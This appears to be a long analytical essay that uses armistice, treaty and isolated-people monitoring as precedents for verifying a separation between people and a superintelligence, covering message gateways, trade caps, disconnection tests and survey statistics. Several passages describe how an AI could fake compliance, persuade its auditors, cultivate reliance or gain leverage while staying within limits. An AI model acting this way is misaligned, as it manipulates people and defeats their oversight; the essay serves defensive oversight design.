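The armistice is more useful when a violation depends only on where something is. On 21 September 2026, two explosions in the zone injured three South Korean soldiers. *UN Command says Armistice Agreement violation occurred over DMZ mine blast* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that investigators identified an active North Korean mine on the southern side of the line, and that the United Nations Command ruled this a violation. North Korea denied involvement and accused the South of making up the findings. The mine's position doesn't show when it was laid or on whose orders, but the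 Command did not need to know that to find a violation. It would need to know more to decide on a response, and in October it was not disclosing its plans (Yi, 2026, in *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps*).

### Sinai

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return it in the 1979 peace treaty. The treaty divided the area near the border into four zones, three in Egypt and a narrow one in Israel. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the zone nearest the Suez Canal, and 4,000 border troops with light weapons in the middle zone. Only Egyptian police and the inspectors may be stationed in the zone next to Israel. Israel may keep 4,000 troops in its own zone, but no tanks.

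The treaty between Egypt and Israel assigned checks to the United Nations, but the Security Council could not agree to send a force. The two countries therefore created their own, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), as its *Protocol* explains. The MFO began work on 25 April 1982 (Orion, 2016, *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*). The treaty calls for checks at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either country.

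The instruments are fairly simple. MFO's *News & Media* mentions a civilian observation unit, a coastal patrol and an aviation company. Observers drive or fly to a site, count what they see and report it to both governments. Before the MFO existed, American civilians watched two mountain passes in Sinai with sensors that picked up vibration, sound, metal and body heat. The sensors could detect a truck, but someone usually had to look to see what was in it.

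Since 2005, the MFO has also checked the Egyptian guards along the border with Gaza. It verifies the number, characteristics and location of personnel, weapons, equipment and infrastructure there, according to MFO's *Our mission*. For years, smugglers moved food, cement and weapons through tunnels under that border, and the MFO could report how many guards were on duty without knowing how much was passing through the tunnels.

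Egypt has sent more forces into Sinai than the treaty's original limits allow, often with Israel's consent, to fight armed groups there. Troop numbers can therefore exceed those limits without a violation, as long as both countries agree to the change.

Construction has caused a different kind of dispute. Israeli officials complained that Egypt had lengthened runways in Sinai so that fighter jets could use them and had built underground facilities suitable for storing missiles. According to TRT World, they said they had no evidence of missiles there, but that Egypt had not given a reasonable explanation for the facilities. Observers can measure a runway, but they have no right to read the plans in Cairo that would show whether Egypt intends to land fighters on it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mounting concern in Israel over the Egyptian military "presence" in Sinai* (2026) reports that Israeli media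 were again alleging violations in December 2026.

In a separate annex of the peace treaty, on normal relations, both countries promise to abstain from hostile propaganda against each other. The MFO doesn't check whether they keep this promise, and nobody else is assigned to. In 2002, Egyptian television showed a drama series that drew on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. Israel and the United States protested, and Egyptian officials denied that the series was antisemitic. Anyone could watch the episodes, but the treaty gave nobody the authority to rule on whether they broke the promise.

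### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty has the broadest inspection rules of these arrangements. Under Article VII, each country with a full vote in Antarctic affairs may appoint observers, who can go anywhere on the continent at any time. They may inspect every station and its equipment, board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and photograph anything from the air. Countries must also give advance notice of their expeditions and of any soldiers they send.

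Countries have carried out roughly 60 inspections since 1963, most of them by a small group of mainly wealthy states. Inspectors usually arrive in summer, work through a checklist for several hours and publish a report. No inspector has reported a breach of the ban on military bases and weapons tests.

That record is encouraging, but Antarctica was easy to keep demilitarised because it is extremely cold and far from any likely military target. The treaty's main rule also depends on purpose. It bans "measures of a military nature" but lets countries use soldiers and military equipment for science, so an inspector who finds an air force plane at a station has to find out what it is being used for.

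Satellite dishes are harder to judge than planes because a dish that collects weather data could also serve an army, and the two uses may look the same from outside. CSIS warned in 2023 that a new Chinese station on the Ross Sea was well placed to pick up signals from Australia and New Zealand, though the same antenna could also do useful research. An inspector can examine the antenna on site, but would have to trace the data back to China to learn who used them.

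The outside world has affected Antarctica most through a route that the treaty doesn't cover. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer above their station was thinning badly each spring. The cause was chlorofluorocarbons, gases from refrigerators and spray cans used almost entirely on other continents, so every station could have passed inspection that year. The scientists noticed the change because they had been measuring ozone at the same place since the 1950s, before most of the damage.

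### Peoples living in isolation

Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, used to send expeditions to contact isolated peoples. The results were often disastrous. After the Matis people of the Javari Valley, in the western Amazon, came into regular contact with outsiders in the late 1970s, disease probably killed more than half of them. In 1987, the agency adopted a policy of leaving isolated groups alone unless their survival was in danger.

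The Javari Valley is now a protected territory about the size of Austria, with more isolated groups than anywhere else in Brazil. FUNAI staff run checkpoints on the rivers and look for gardens in satellite images. They also fly over the forest and search on foot for abandoned camps, so they can learn roughly where people live without meeting them.

In July 2025, the Guardian and the Brazilian newspaper O Globo reported that solar-powered audio devices had turned up in the Javari Valley. The devices were about the size of a mobile phone and played Bible passages and talks in Portuguese and Spanish. The reporters found one in a village of the Korubo, some of whom have contact with outsiders while relatives nearby remain isolated. Residents spoke of as many as seven devices, but the reporters could obtain pictures of only one. The American Baptist organisation that made the devices said it didn't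 go where it was not allowed, but knew of other missionaries who did.

A checkpoint could have found such a device by searching bags, and anyone who speaks Portuguese can report what it plays. It is much harder to establish who brought it and how it affects listeners. With a solar panel, it can keep playing for years after the person who left it has gone home. Some listeners may not understand the language, like the Croats who could receive Hungarian radio.

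Other effects reach isolated people unintentionally. Influenza can pass from a trader to a villager to an isolated relative. In 2014, a small isolated group in the state of Acre approached a village and soon came down with a respiratory infection, which government doctors treated. Gold miners use mercury, which enters rivers and builds up in fish that people eat far downstream. Doctors can measure mercury in the hair of villagers who agree to a test, but testing isolated people would break the rule against contact that is meant to protect them.

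Even killings can be impossible to confirm. In 2017, gold miners reportedly boasted in a bar that they had killed about ten isolated people near the Jandiatuba River. Prosecutors investigated but could not establish whether the killings had happened.

India guards a simpler border around North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. Government expeditions left coconuts and other gifts there for decades, until the 1990s. Indian law now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles, and officials watch from boats and aircraft. For the 2011 census, they counted 15 people from offshore. Other estimates run from about 50 to 200, so India does not know the island's population to within a factor of ten.

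Outsiders have got through several times. In 2018, islanders killed John Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. In March 2025, another American landed for about five minutes, left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut, and filmed his visit. Police arrested him two days later. The islanders have also made arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships, including a freighter that ran aground in 1981. That accidental wreck probably changed their hunting more than any expedition did.

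### What a count can settle

| Place | What people could count or locate | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Balloons, loudspeakers, a mine | Whether a broadcast was self-defence |
| Sinai | Troops, tanks, runways | What the underground facilities were for |
| Antarctica | Stations, soldiers, antennas | Who used the data from an antenna |
| Javari Valley and North Sentinel | Boats, landings, an audio device | Who sent the device and what it changed |

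Counting works between enemies because both can repeat it. If Israel doubts that Egypt has 230 tanks in a zone, observers can count again without relying on anyone's account of why the tanks are there. Intentions can't be checked this way, since a runway built for cargo planes looks much like one built for fighters.

The content of a message was partly verifiable. South Koreans could record a loudspeaker, and North Korean police could plug in a USB stick and watch the dramas. It was harder to judge whether the content was hostile or how it affected the people who heard it. Inspectors might not even have a recording of a private conversation.

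The Korean ports are the clearest exception to the idea that equipment is easy to verify. Aircraft are easy to count, but the inspectors could count only what came through ten agreed places. Counting also requires an agreed unit. The armistice allowed each weapon to be replaced with another of the same type, a rule that made less sense as factories stopped producing the models of 1953. This problem would arise much sooner with computer hardware, because a new chip may do the work of many old ones and an AI could improve its software without changing the number of chips.

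Ozone loss is an exception. It crossed a continent's border without anyone entering or sending a message, yet scientists measured it, explained it and traced it to its source. In 1987, governments agreed to limit production of the gases responsible, which they could measure at the factories. But instruments can track ozone for decades, and the companies making the gases were not changing their methods to avoid detection. People's opinions are harder to measure, and an AI might notice which measurements the inspectors relied on.

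### When one side cannot inspect the other

In Korea, Sinai and Antarctica, the inspectors were about as capable as the people they inspected. An officer who counts tanks knows what a tank can do because his own army has some. Israeli officials could suspect that a runway was meant for fighter jets because they knew how much runway a fighter needs. But human inspectors examining a superintelligence's equipment might not recognise what it was for.

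The isolated peoples are closer to the position humans would be in. The gap in technology is enormous, and the stronger side made the rule and polices itself. Nobody on North Sentinel Island can read the coast guard's patrol logs, complain to an Indian court, or find out when the policy changes. In 2020, Brazil's government put a former missionary in charge of FUNAI's department for isolated peoples. The people whose isolation he was supposed to protect could not have known about his appointment. He left later that year after a legal fight.

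The rule has still done some good. India has mostly left North Sentinel alone for about 30 years, although the islanders could do almost nothing to force it to. This is evidence that a much stronger party can restrain itself without inspection by the weaker one. It is weaker evidence about an AI, because many Indians care what happens to the islanders and the island has little that anyone wants. The Javari Valley has gold, timber and valuable fish, and outsiders invade it far more often.

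Most of the intruders in both places were private individuals breaking their own government's law. A single AI might control its machines better than Brazil controls its miners, which would mean fewer accidental or unauthorised entries. But if the AI decided to enter, its side would have no separate police force to stop it.

People in the Javari Valley do some of the inspecting that their isolated neighbours cannot do themselves. Since 2021, the indigenous organisation Univaja has sent out patrols with drones and GPS equipment to record illegal fishing and hunting. Its members know the forest and can take cases to Brazilian prosecutors. The work is dangerous. In 2022, men involved in illegal fishing killed Bruno Pereira, who had helped train the patrols, and the journalist Dom Phillips. People separating from an AI would have an advantage over the isolated groups, because they would know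 the AI exists and could set up instruments and record a baseline before agreeing to a separation.

After the tsunami of December 2004, an Indian coast guard helicopter flew over North Sentinel to see whether anyone had survived. A man ran onto the beach and aimed an arrow at it, so the crew knew there were survivors. The man could see that something had entered his territory, but he had no way to tell why it had come.

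## What a checkable separation would have to cover

On 4 November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within city limits. Council member Dave Rollo, who proposed the ban, acknowledged that no such system had arrived yet. Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign it. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that she questioned how the city could enforce the ban without monitoring private digital activity.

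A resident of Bloomington could talk to a superintelligence whose computers were in another state. Inspectors who searched every building in the city would find only a phone, and they would have to read its contents to learn more. A treaty with a superintelligence would have the same problem, so for each channel it would have to set limits that people could check without watching everyone all the time.

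Such a treaty might contain the terms below. Nobody has tried them on a superintelligence. The last column shows whether each term has some evidence behind it or rests on reasoning alone.

| Channel | Limit | What to measure | Who measures | How to fake compliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | One public gateway, a cap on words, a delay before release | Words sent, number of readers, time held | Gateway clerks, and residents who read the public log | Put arguments in manuals, software or letters from relatives | Experiments for the cap on words; reasoning for the rest |
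| Trade | A maximum share of each essential good, plus stockpiles | Quantities, origin of parts, days of stock | Customs officers and auditors | Sell through other countries, or cut prices so that the share looks small | Economic models for why shares matter; reasoning for the caps and stockpiles |
| Resources | Minimum sunlight and river flow, reserved orbits and radio bands, limits on dams and solar collectors | Light and flow hour by hour, objects in orbit, radio signals | People with their own instruments on both sides of the border | Blame the weather, or hide bad days in a good average | The Indus dispute for water; reasoning for the rest |
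| Infrastructure | A human-owned substitute for each essential service, regular disconnection tests | How long services run alone, how many errors staff catch | Operators, with inspectors from elsewhere watching | Bring in extra staff for the test, or run the backup on the AI's software | The Baltic grid for testing; reasoning for how long and how often |
| People acting for the AI | Registration of paid or instructed work | Payments and contracts | Financial investigators and courts | Use front companies and staff who don't know their employer | Real incidents for the danger; reasoning for the remedy |

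### Messages

The treaty could require everything the AI writes to pass through one gateway run by people. Clerks would count the words, hold each message for a day and then publish it in a log that every resident can read.

The word cap has the best evidence behind it, since an AI held to human speed and length lost its lead over coached debaters. In that experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited message length by instructing the AI to write briefly. A superintelligence might not follow such an instruction, so the gateway would have to reject any message over the limit.

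Limiting the number of words sent would not be enough. A limit of 10,000 words a day for a territory of a million people would allow only about five private conversations of the length in the experiments, but the AI could also write one 200-word leaflet for everyone to read, and leaflets can be persuasive too. The treaty would therefore also need a rule about timing, such as a ban on messages about a vote in the months before it.

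A public log would let opponents answer the AI and would stop it from making incompatible promises to different people. It would also discourage a woman from asking about her cancer. Her doctor could ask for her without giving her name, although in a small town the neighbours might guess who she was.

The territory could instead choose a few dozen doctors and engineers to read the AI's messages and decide what to pass on. Inspectors could then interview every reader, but the AI would need to win over only those few dozen people. The inspectors would be targets as well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could use persuasion on its auditors.

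One way to protect these readers is to replace them often. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from one round to the next:

*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Here *η* is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance, and *δ* is how fast reliance fades by itself. The AI is optimizing for the person's approval. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The second answer gets somewhat less approval now, but people who rely on an adviser tend to rate it more highly later.

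In Oberman's example, reliance doesn't fade, and a message that builds it loses the AI 0.1 units of approval but gains it 0.01 in every later round. The AI values each round 5% less than the one before, so the gains from 14 later rounds are worth 0.097 to it and the gains from 15 are worth 0.102. The AI therefore has a reason to build reliance if the relationship restarts after 16 rounds, but not if it restarts after 15. If the relationship never ends, the formulas imply that the AI will send 64 such messages and then stop, with the person following its advice about 47% of the time.

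The numbers are invented, so a treaty should not adopt the figure of 15 rounds. The useful finding is that the relationship has to end before the AI gets back more than it put in. But this result assumes that reliance falls to zero at each fresh start, and a new doctor whose colleagues all trusted the AI would not start at zero. It also assumes that the AI wants approval. An AI that wanted the territory's land might be willing to lose approval for years.

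### Trade

No study has tested a cap on imports from an AI. The argument for a cap comes from the economics of leverage, in which a supplier's power grows steeply with its market share.

Customs officers would have to apply the cap to quantities instead of spending. Suppose a town uses 100 vials of insulin a day. It buys 80 from the AI at £1 each and 20 from its own plant at £20 each. The AI receives £80 of the £480 the town spends, or 17%, which would satisfy a 20% cap on spending even though the AI supplies 80% of the insulin.

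A stockpile also lasts longer if the AI's share of the supply is low. If the AI supplies 20% of the insulin and the other suppliers carry on, a stock equal to 90 days' use can fill the gap for 450 days. If the AI supplies 80%, the same stock lasts about 112 days. Inspectors can count boxes in a warehouse, but they should also open some and check the expiry dates.

### Sunlight, water, orbits and radio

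Without the AI's help, people can measure much of what reaches them. Sunlight above the atmosphere varies by only about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle, so a human-run satellite would easily detect a loss of 1%. Clouds would make the loss harder to detect from the ground. To monitor the river, people would need their own gauges upstream as well as at the border.

The limits would have to cover short periods, because a river can meet its monthly average flow by running dry for three weeks and flooding the town in the fourth.

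A meter detects a loss only after it has begun, so the treaty should also restrict what the AI may build, as the Indus treaty restricted reservoirs. The treaty could limit how much water the AI stores upstream and how many solar collectors it puts between Earth and the Sun.

Orbits and radio bands are harder to monitor. Radar can detect a satellite without showing who controls it, and a weak signal spread over many frequencies can look like noise. People would also have to build the monitoring instruments themselves, preferably to several different designs, so that the same deception would not work on all of them.

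### Infrastructure

The treaty would require a human-owned substitute for each essential service, and people themselves would probably be tempted to cheat on this term. A spare water plant costs money every year, and neglecting it saves money immediately. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about companies that use AI, argues that a fallback on paper is not enough unless staff can still do the work without AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. A town that kept the manual for its old water plant but let the last engineer retire would have what the paper calls a "fictional" fallback.

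*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that existing rules on emergencies and recovery don't require anyone to be able to provide a service without AI. It recommends that an authority with the power to stop AI systems have a plan for working without them, because the office that ordered a disconnection might otherwise lose its own phones and records. Where an AI controls physical equipment, the paper also recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training.

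Inspectors could also measure what share of actions AI starts and how often people override it, as *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests. An override rate of 1% could mean that the AI's recommendations are excellent or that operators have stopped reading them. To find out which, inspectors could slip in 20 recommendations that they know to be wrong. If operators catch 19 of them, they are still checking what the AI recommends.

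### People who act for the AI

The simplest rule would require anyone who does paid work for the AI, or follows its instructions, to register. Since 1938, the United States has had a similar law for people who do political work for foreign governments. Investigators could enforce the AI rule by tracing payments.

The rule should not cover people who merely agree with the AI. Suppose a resident reads one of its arguments in the public log, finds it convincing and spends her weekends campaigning for land sales. The AI has influenced her, but it doesn't pay or direct her. If a government could call her an agent, it could silence almost anyone the same way, and it would have to monitor private conversations to do it. Limiting investigators to payments above a certain size would protect residents better, but investigators would then miss every unpaid helper.

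### What a 30-day test and a 20% cap would catch

Suppose the treaty lets the AI supply at most 20% of each essential good, by quantity, and the town cuts every link to the AI for 30 days once a year. How quickly the town would feel the loss mostly determines whether this test reveals a dependence.

| What the town gets from the AI | When a cut would be felt | Would the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
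| Frequency control for the power grid | Within minutes | Yes |
| Software that checks its licence every week | Within a week | Yes |
| Insulin, with 60 days' stock | After about 300 days | Only if inspectors count the stock |
| Spare parts for water pumps | After months or years | Probably not |
| Seed for the next crop | At the next sowing | Only if the test covers the sowing season |
| Skills that people have stopped practising | When something unusual goes wrong | Rarely |

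In the insulin row, losing the AI's 20% leaves the town short by six days' supply over the month. The stock drops from 60 days to 54 and nobody falls ill, so a test that looked only for failures would find nothing. By counting the boxes, inspectors can work out that the stock would last 300 days at that rate. If it had dropped to 45 instead, they would know that the town had lost half its supply, perhaps because its own plant used an ingredient from the AI. Counting therefore lets the test check the cap as well, without anyone running out of insulin.

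A short test will usually miss rare problems. If a fault that only the AI knows how to fix occurs at random about once a year, the chance that it occurs during a particular 30-day test is about 8%. Running one such test a year for 12 years, each in a different month, would raise the chance of seeing the fault at least once to about 63%.

Skills may need more practice than an annual test provides. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose abilities that they hand over to AI. In the model, when the AI is very capable, doing 20% of tasks without it preserves 92% more ability than the baseline. A month-long test each year would cover only 8% of the time. The model also implies that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. That seems far too long for skills that people can relearn from books or from a neighbouring country's teachers,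 and the paper presents its main threshold as an untested hypothesis.

The cap has a different weakness, because it ignores how easily buyers can replace a supplier. By the standard formula for losing a supplier, cutting off one with a 20% share raises the cost of a group of goods by about 6% if substitutes are good (*σ* = 5) and by 25% if they are poor (*σ* = 2). If they are very poor (*σ* = 1.2), the cost triples. So 20% might be a reasonable cap for shoes but a dangerous one for insulin. Customs officers could still get an early warning by tracking the share against the cap, since a rise from 5% to 19% over three years shows that the town is becoming more dependent on the supplier.

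The cap would reveal very little if it applied to total imports. A territory that imported £1 billion of goods a year could buy all its insulin from the AI for £5 million, and the AI's share would be 0.5%. The disconnection test would expose that dependence once the inspectors counted the insulin in stock.

A town could pass both checks and still drop a tax because the AI might dislike it. To find out whether people's opinions have changed, inspectors would have to ask them.

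### Detecting a small shift in opinion

Suppose about half the residents support land sales, and inspectors want to know whether the AI's messages have moved that share by 2 percentage points. That is enough to turn 49% into 51% and win a vote. The inspectors survey one group that received the messages and one that didn't.

Two kinds of error matter. Inspectors usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. They also want a good chance, say 80%, of detecting a 2-point difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then

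(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when opinion is evenly split, and the 2 is there because both groups contribute error.

Detecting a smaller shift in opinion takes many more people. A 12-point shift would take about 270 people in each group, while a 1-point shift would take about 39,000. An AI that moved opinion by 1 point a year would therefore be very hard to catch in any one year.

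If inspectors repeated the survey every month, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the AI had done nothing. They could demand stronger evidence to cut the chance of a false alarm in each survey from 5% to 0.5%, but then they would need about 16,600 people in each group.

If the AI's messages have reached everyone, inspectors cannot isolate their effect, however many people they interview. They could survey 9,800 people before a campaign and 9,800 after it and show that support had gone from 49% to 51%, but not why. The harvest may have failed in between, or a popular mayor may have changed sides.

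### The price of a comparison group

Communities that the AI's messages don't reach could serve as the comparison. Some villages would probably volunteer to stay out of contact, but people in those villages are likely to dislike land sales already. A lottery among villages would be a fairer test but much harder to justify to the villages that lost.

The survey would also need more people. Neighbours tend to think alike, so surveying 100 people in one village gives inspectors less information than surveying 100 people from across the territory. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number surveyed per village and *ρ* measures how alike neighbours' answers are. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.02, the 9,800 becomes about 29,000, or roughly 300 villages in each group. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce the required sample, perhaps by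 half or more.

If each village has 500 residents, the lottery would keep 150,000 people away from the AI. Suppose its medicine prevents 40 deaths a year for every 100,000 people. Withholding everything would then lead to about 60 more deaths a year, which no inspector should accept for the sake of a survey.

Inspectors could deliver the medicine and withhold only the messages. This would harm a village much less, although it would still miss useful advice, and inspectors could no longer use the comparison to tell how far the medicine itself had made people grateful or cautious. East German districts cut off from West German television later saw more violence against foreigners, which is another reason to be careful about withholding messages.

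A fairer plan would let every village receive the messages eventually and use the lottery only to decide the order. The last villages might wait two years. Inspectors could measure the effects until the last village joined. They would then lose their comparison group, just as slow influence was starting to add up.

Residents would also have to be free to leave. Those who left would often be the ones who most wanted contact, so their village would seem to grow more hostile to the AI. Inspectors could correct for this by continuing to survey the people who left and counting them with their original village. Gossip between villages would be harder to correct for. If half of the AI's effect spread to the villages without messages, a real shift of 4 points would look like a difference of 2 points between the villages with messages and those without.

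### What each regime would cost people

If a treaty only bans the AI from entering the territory, inspectors can easily check compliance, and the people inside give up almost nothing. They can still read what the AI writes and buy whatever it sells. But the AI could fully comply while those people came to depend on it for food, medicine and water.

A ban on all contact would remove the AI's leverage over goods and most of its influence through messages. But in the valley that got its medicine from the AI, ending contact would kill dozens of people a year. People would also lose whatever the AI had found out about floods, crops or the next epidemic.

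A complete ban would be hard to verify as well. People need some contact to read a gauge on the AI's side of the border or ask why the river has fallen. Many would want more than that, much as most East Germans wanted West German television. A government that banned contact would have to police its own citizens, and nobody could log or count the contact that went on in secret.

With limited, metered contact, people still get most of the medicine and knowledge, but they face delays, idle factories and some loss of privacy, and they have to pay inspectors. Oberman acknowledges that a cap limits helpful influence along with harmful influence, and that starting relationships afresh discards memory that helps people. Delays can also be dangerous, since a rule that holds every message for a day would hold up a flood warning. The gateway could immediately release warnings that people can check for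 themselves, such as one about a rising river, and delay requests to buy or vote.

The terms of metered contact could also favour recipes over products. If the AI sends insulin, it gains leverage because it can stop, but it can't take back instructions for making insulin once people have learned to follow them. The instructions might contain a flaw that human chemists would miss, so this works best for products that people can test.

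Metered contact looks like the best of the three for most people, mainly because it lets them have the medicine and still know how much they depend on it. People who wanted a different arrangement could move to a place with more or less contact, although they could carry the AI's ideas into the territory when they visited home.

### Could a superintelligence get its way within the limits?

A far more capable AI might achieve whatever it wanted without breaking any rules. It could choose the ten facts most likely to divide a town council and sell a fifth of everything, and inspectors would still find every figure within its limit.

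Oberman's model makes this objection somewhat more precise. Suppose an outside authority can cap how often people follow the AI's advice. The cap limits how much they can lose from then on, but the general guarantee is weak. If people value each round 5% less than the one before, the guarantee is informative only when the cap is below 5%. The more they care about the distant future, the lower the cap has to be.

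The cap also doesn't undo what the AI has already caused. Suppose people have only a 1% chance of following the AI's advice in each decision, and it always advises something irreversible, such as selling the territory's land. After 100 decisions, the chance that they have followed it at least once is 63%. A low cap therefore gives little protection against an AI that keeps advising irreversible actions.

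Irreversible decisions need a separate rule. *The Law of Stop* notes that the law can require an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect, so that an authorised person can step in. If someone used that time to check each decision and caught 95% of the bad ones, the chance of a sale in the example would fall from 63% to about 5%. The checker would have to be someone who had not also come to rely on the AI.

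The objection is strongest for messages, because their effect depends on how well the AI chooses them, and nobody knows how well a superintelligence could choose. It is weaker for goods. An AI that supplies 20% of a town's insulin can withhold 20% of it, however clever it is. It could stop selling several goods at once, but it can't withdraw what it doesn't supply. Caps on trade and working substitutes would lower its leverage even if inspectors understood nothing about its plans. (They would do nothing to stop an open attack.)

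Lower leverage also lets people leave, at least where they can replace what the AI supplies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered when they have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they are alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people if they can still take those decisions back. A town with its own plant, trained staff and a recent disconnection test can end a bad arrangement knowing in advance what it would lose.

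People would still have to want to leave, and an AI that influenced them might keep them from wanting to. Oberman argues that the protections that work are those that can't be renegotiated in the conversation, but concedes that the people in the institutions enforcing a cap use AI themselves. The territory could set its limits before contact begins and make contact lapse every few years unless residents vote to renew it. Loosening a limit could require two votes a year apart, with no messages from the AI on the subject in between. In the experiments, most of the effect of one conversation faded within a year, so a second vote would give people a fair chance to change their minds, though a superintelligence might have a longer-lasting effect.
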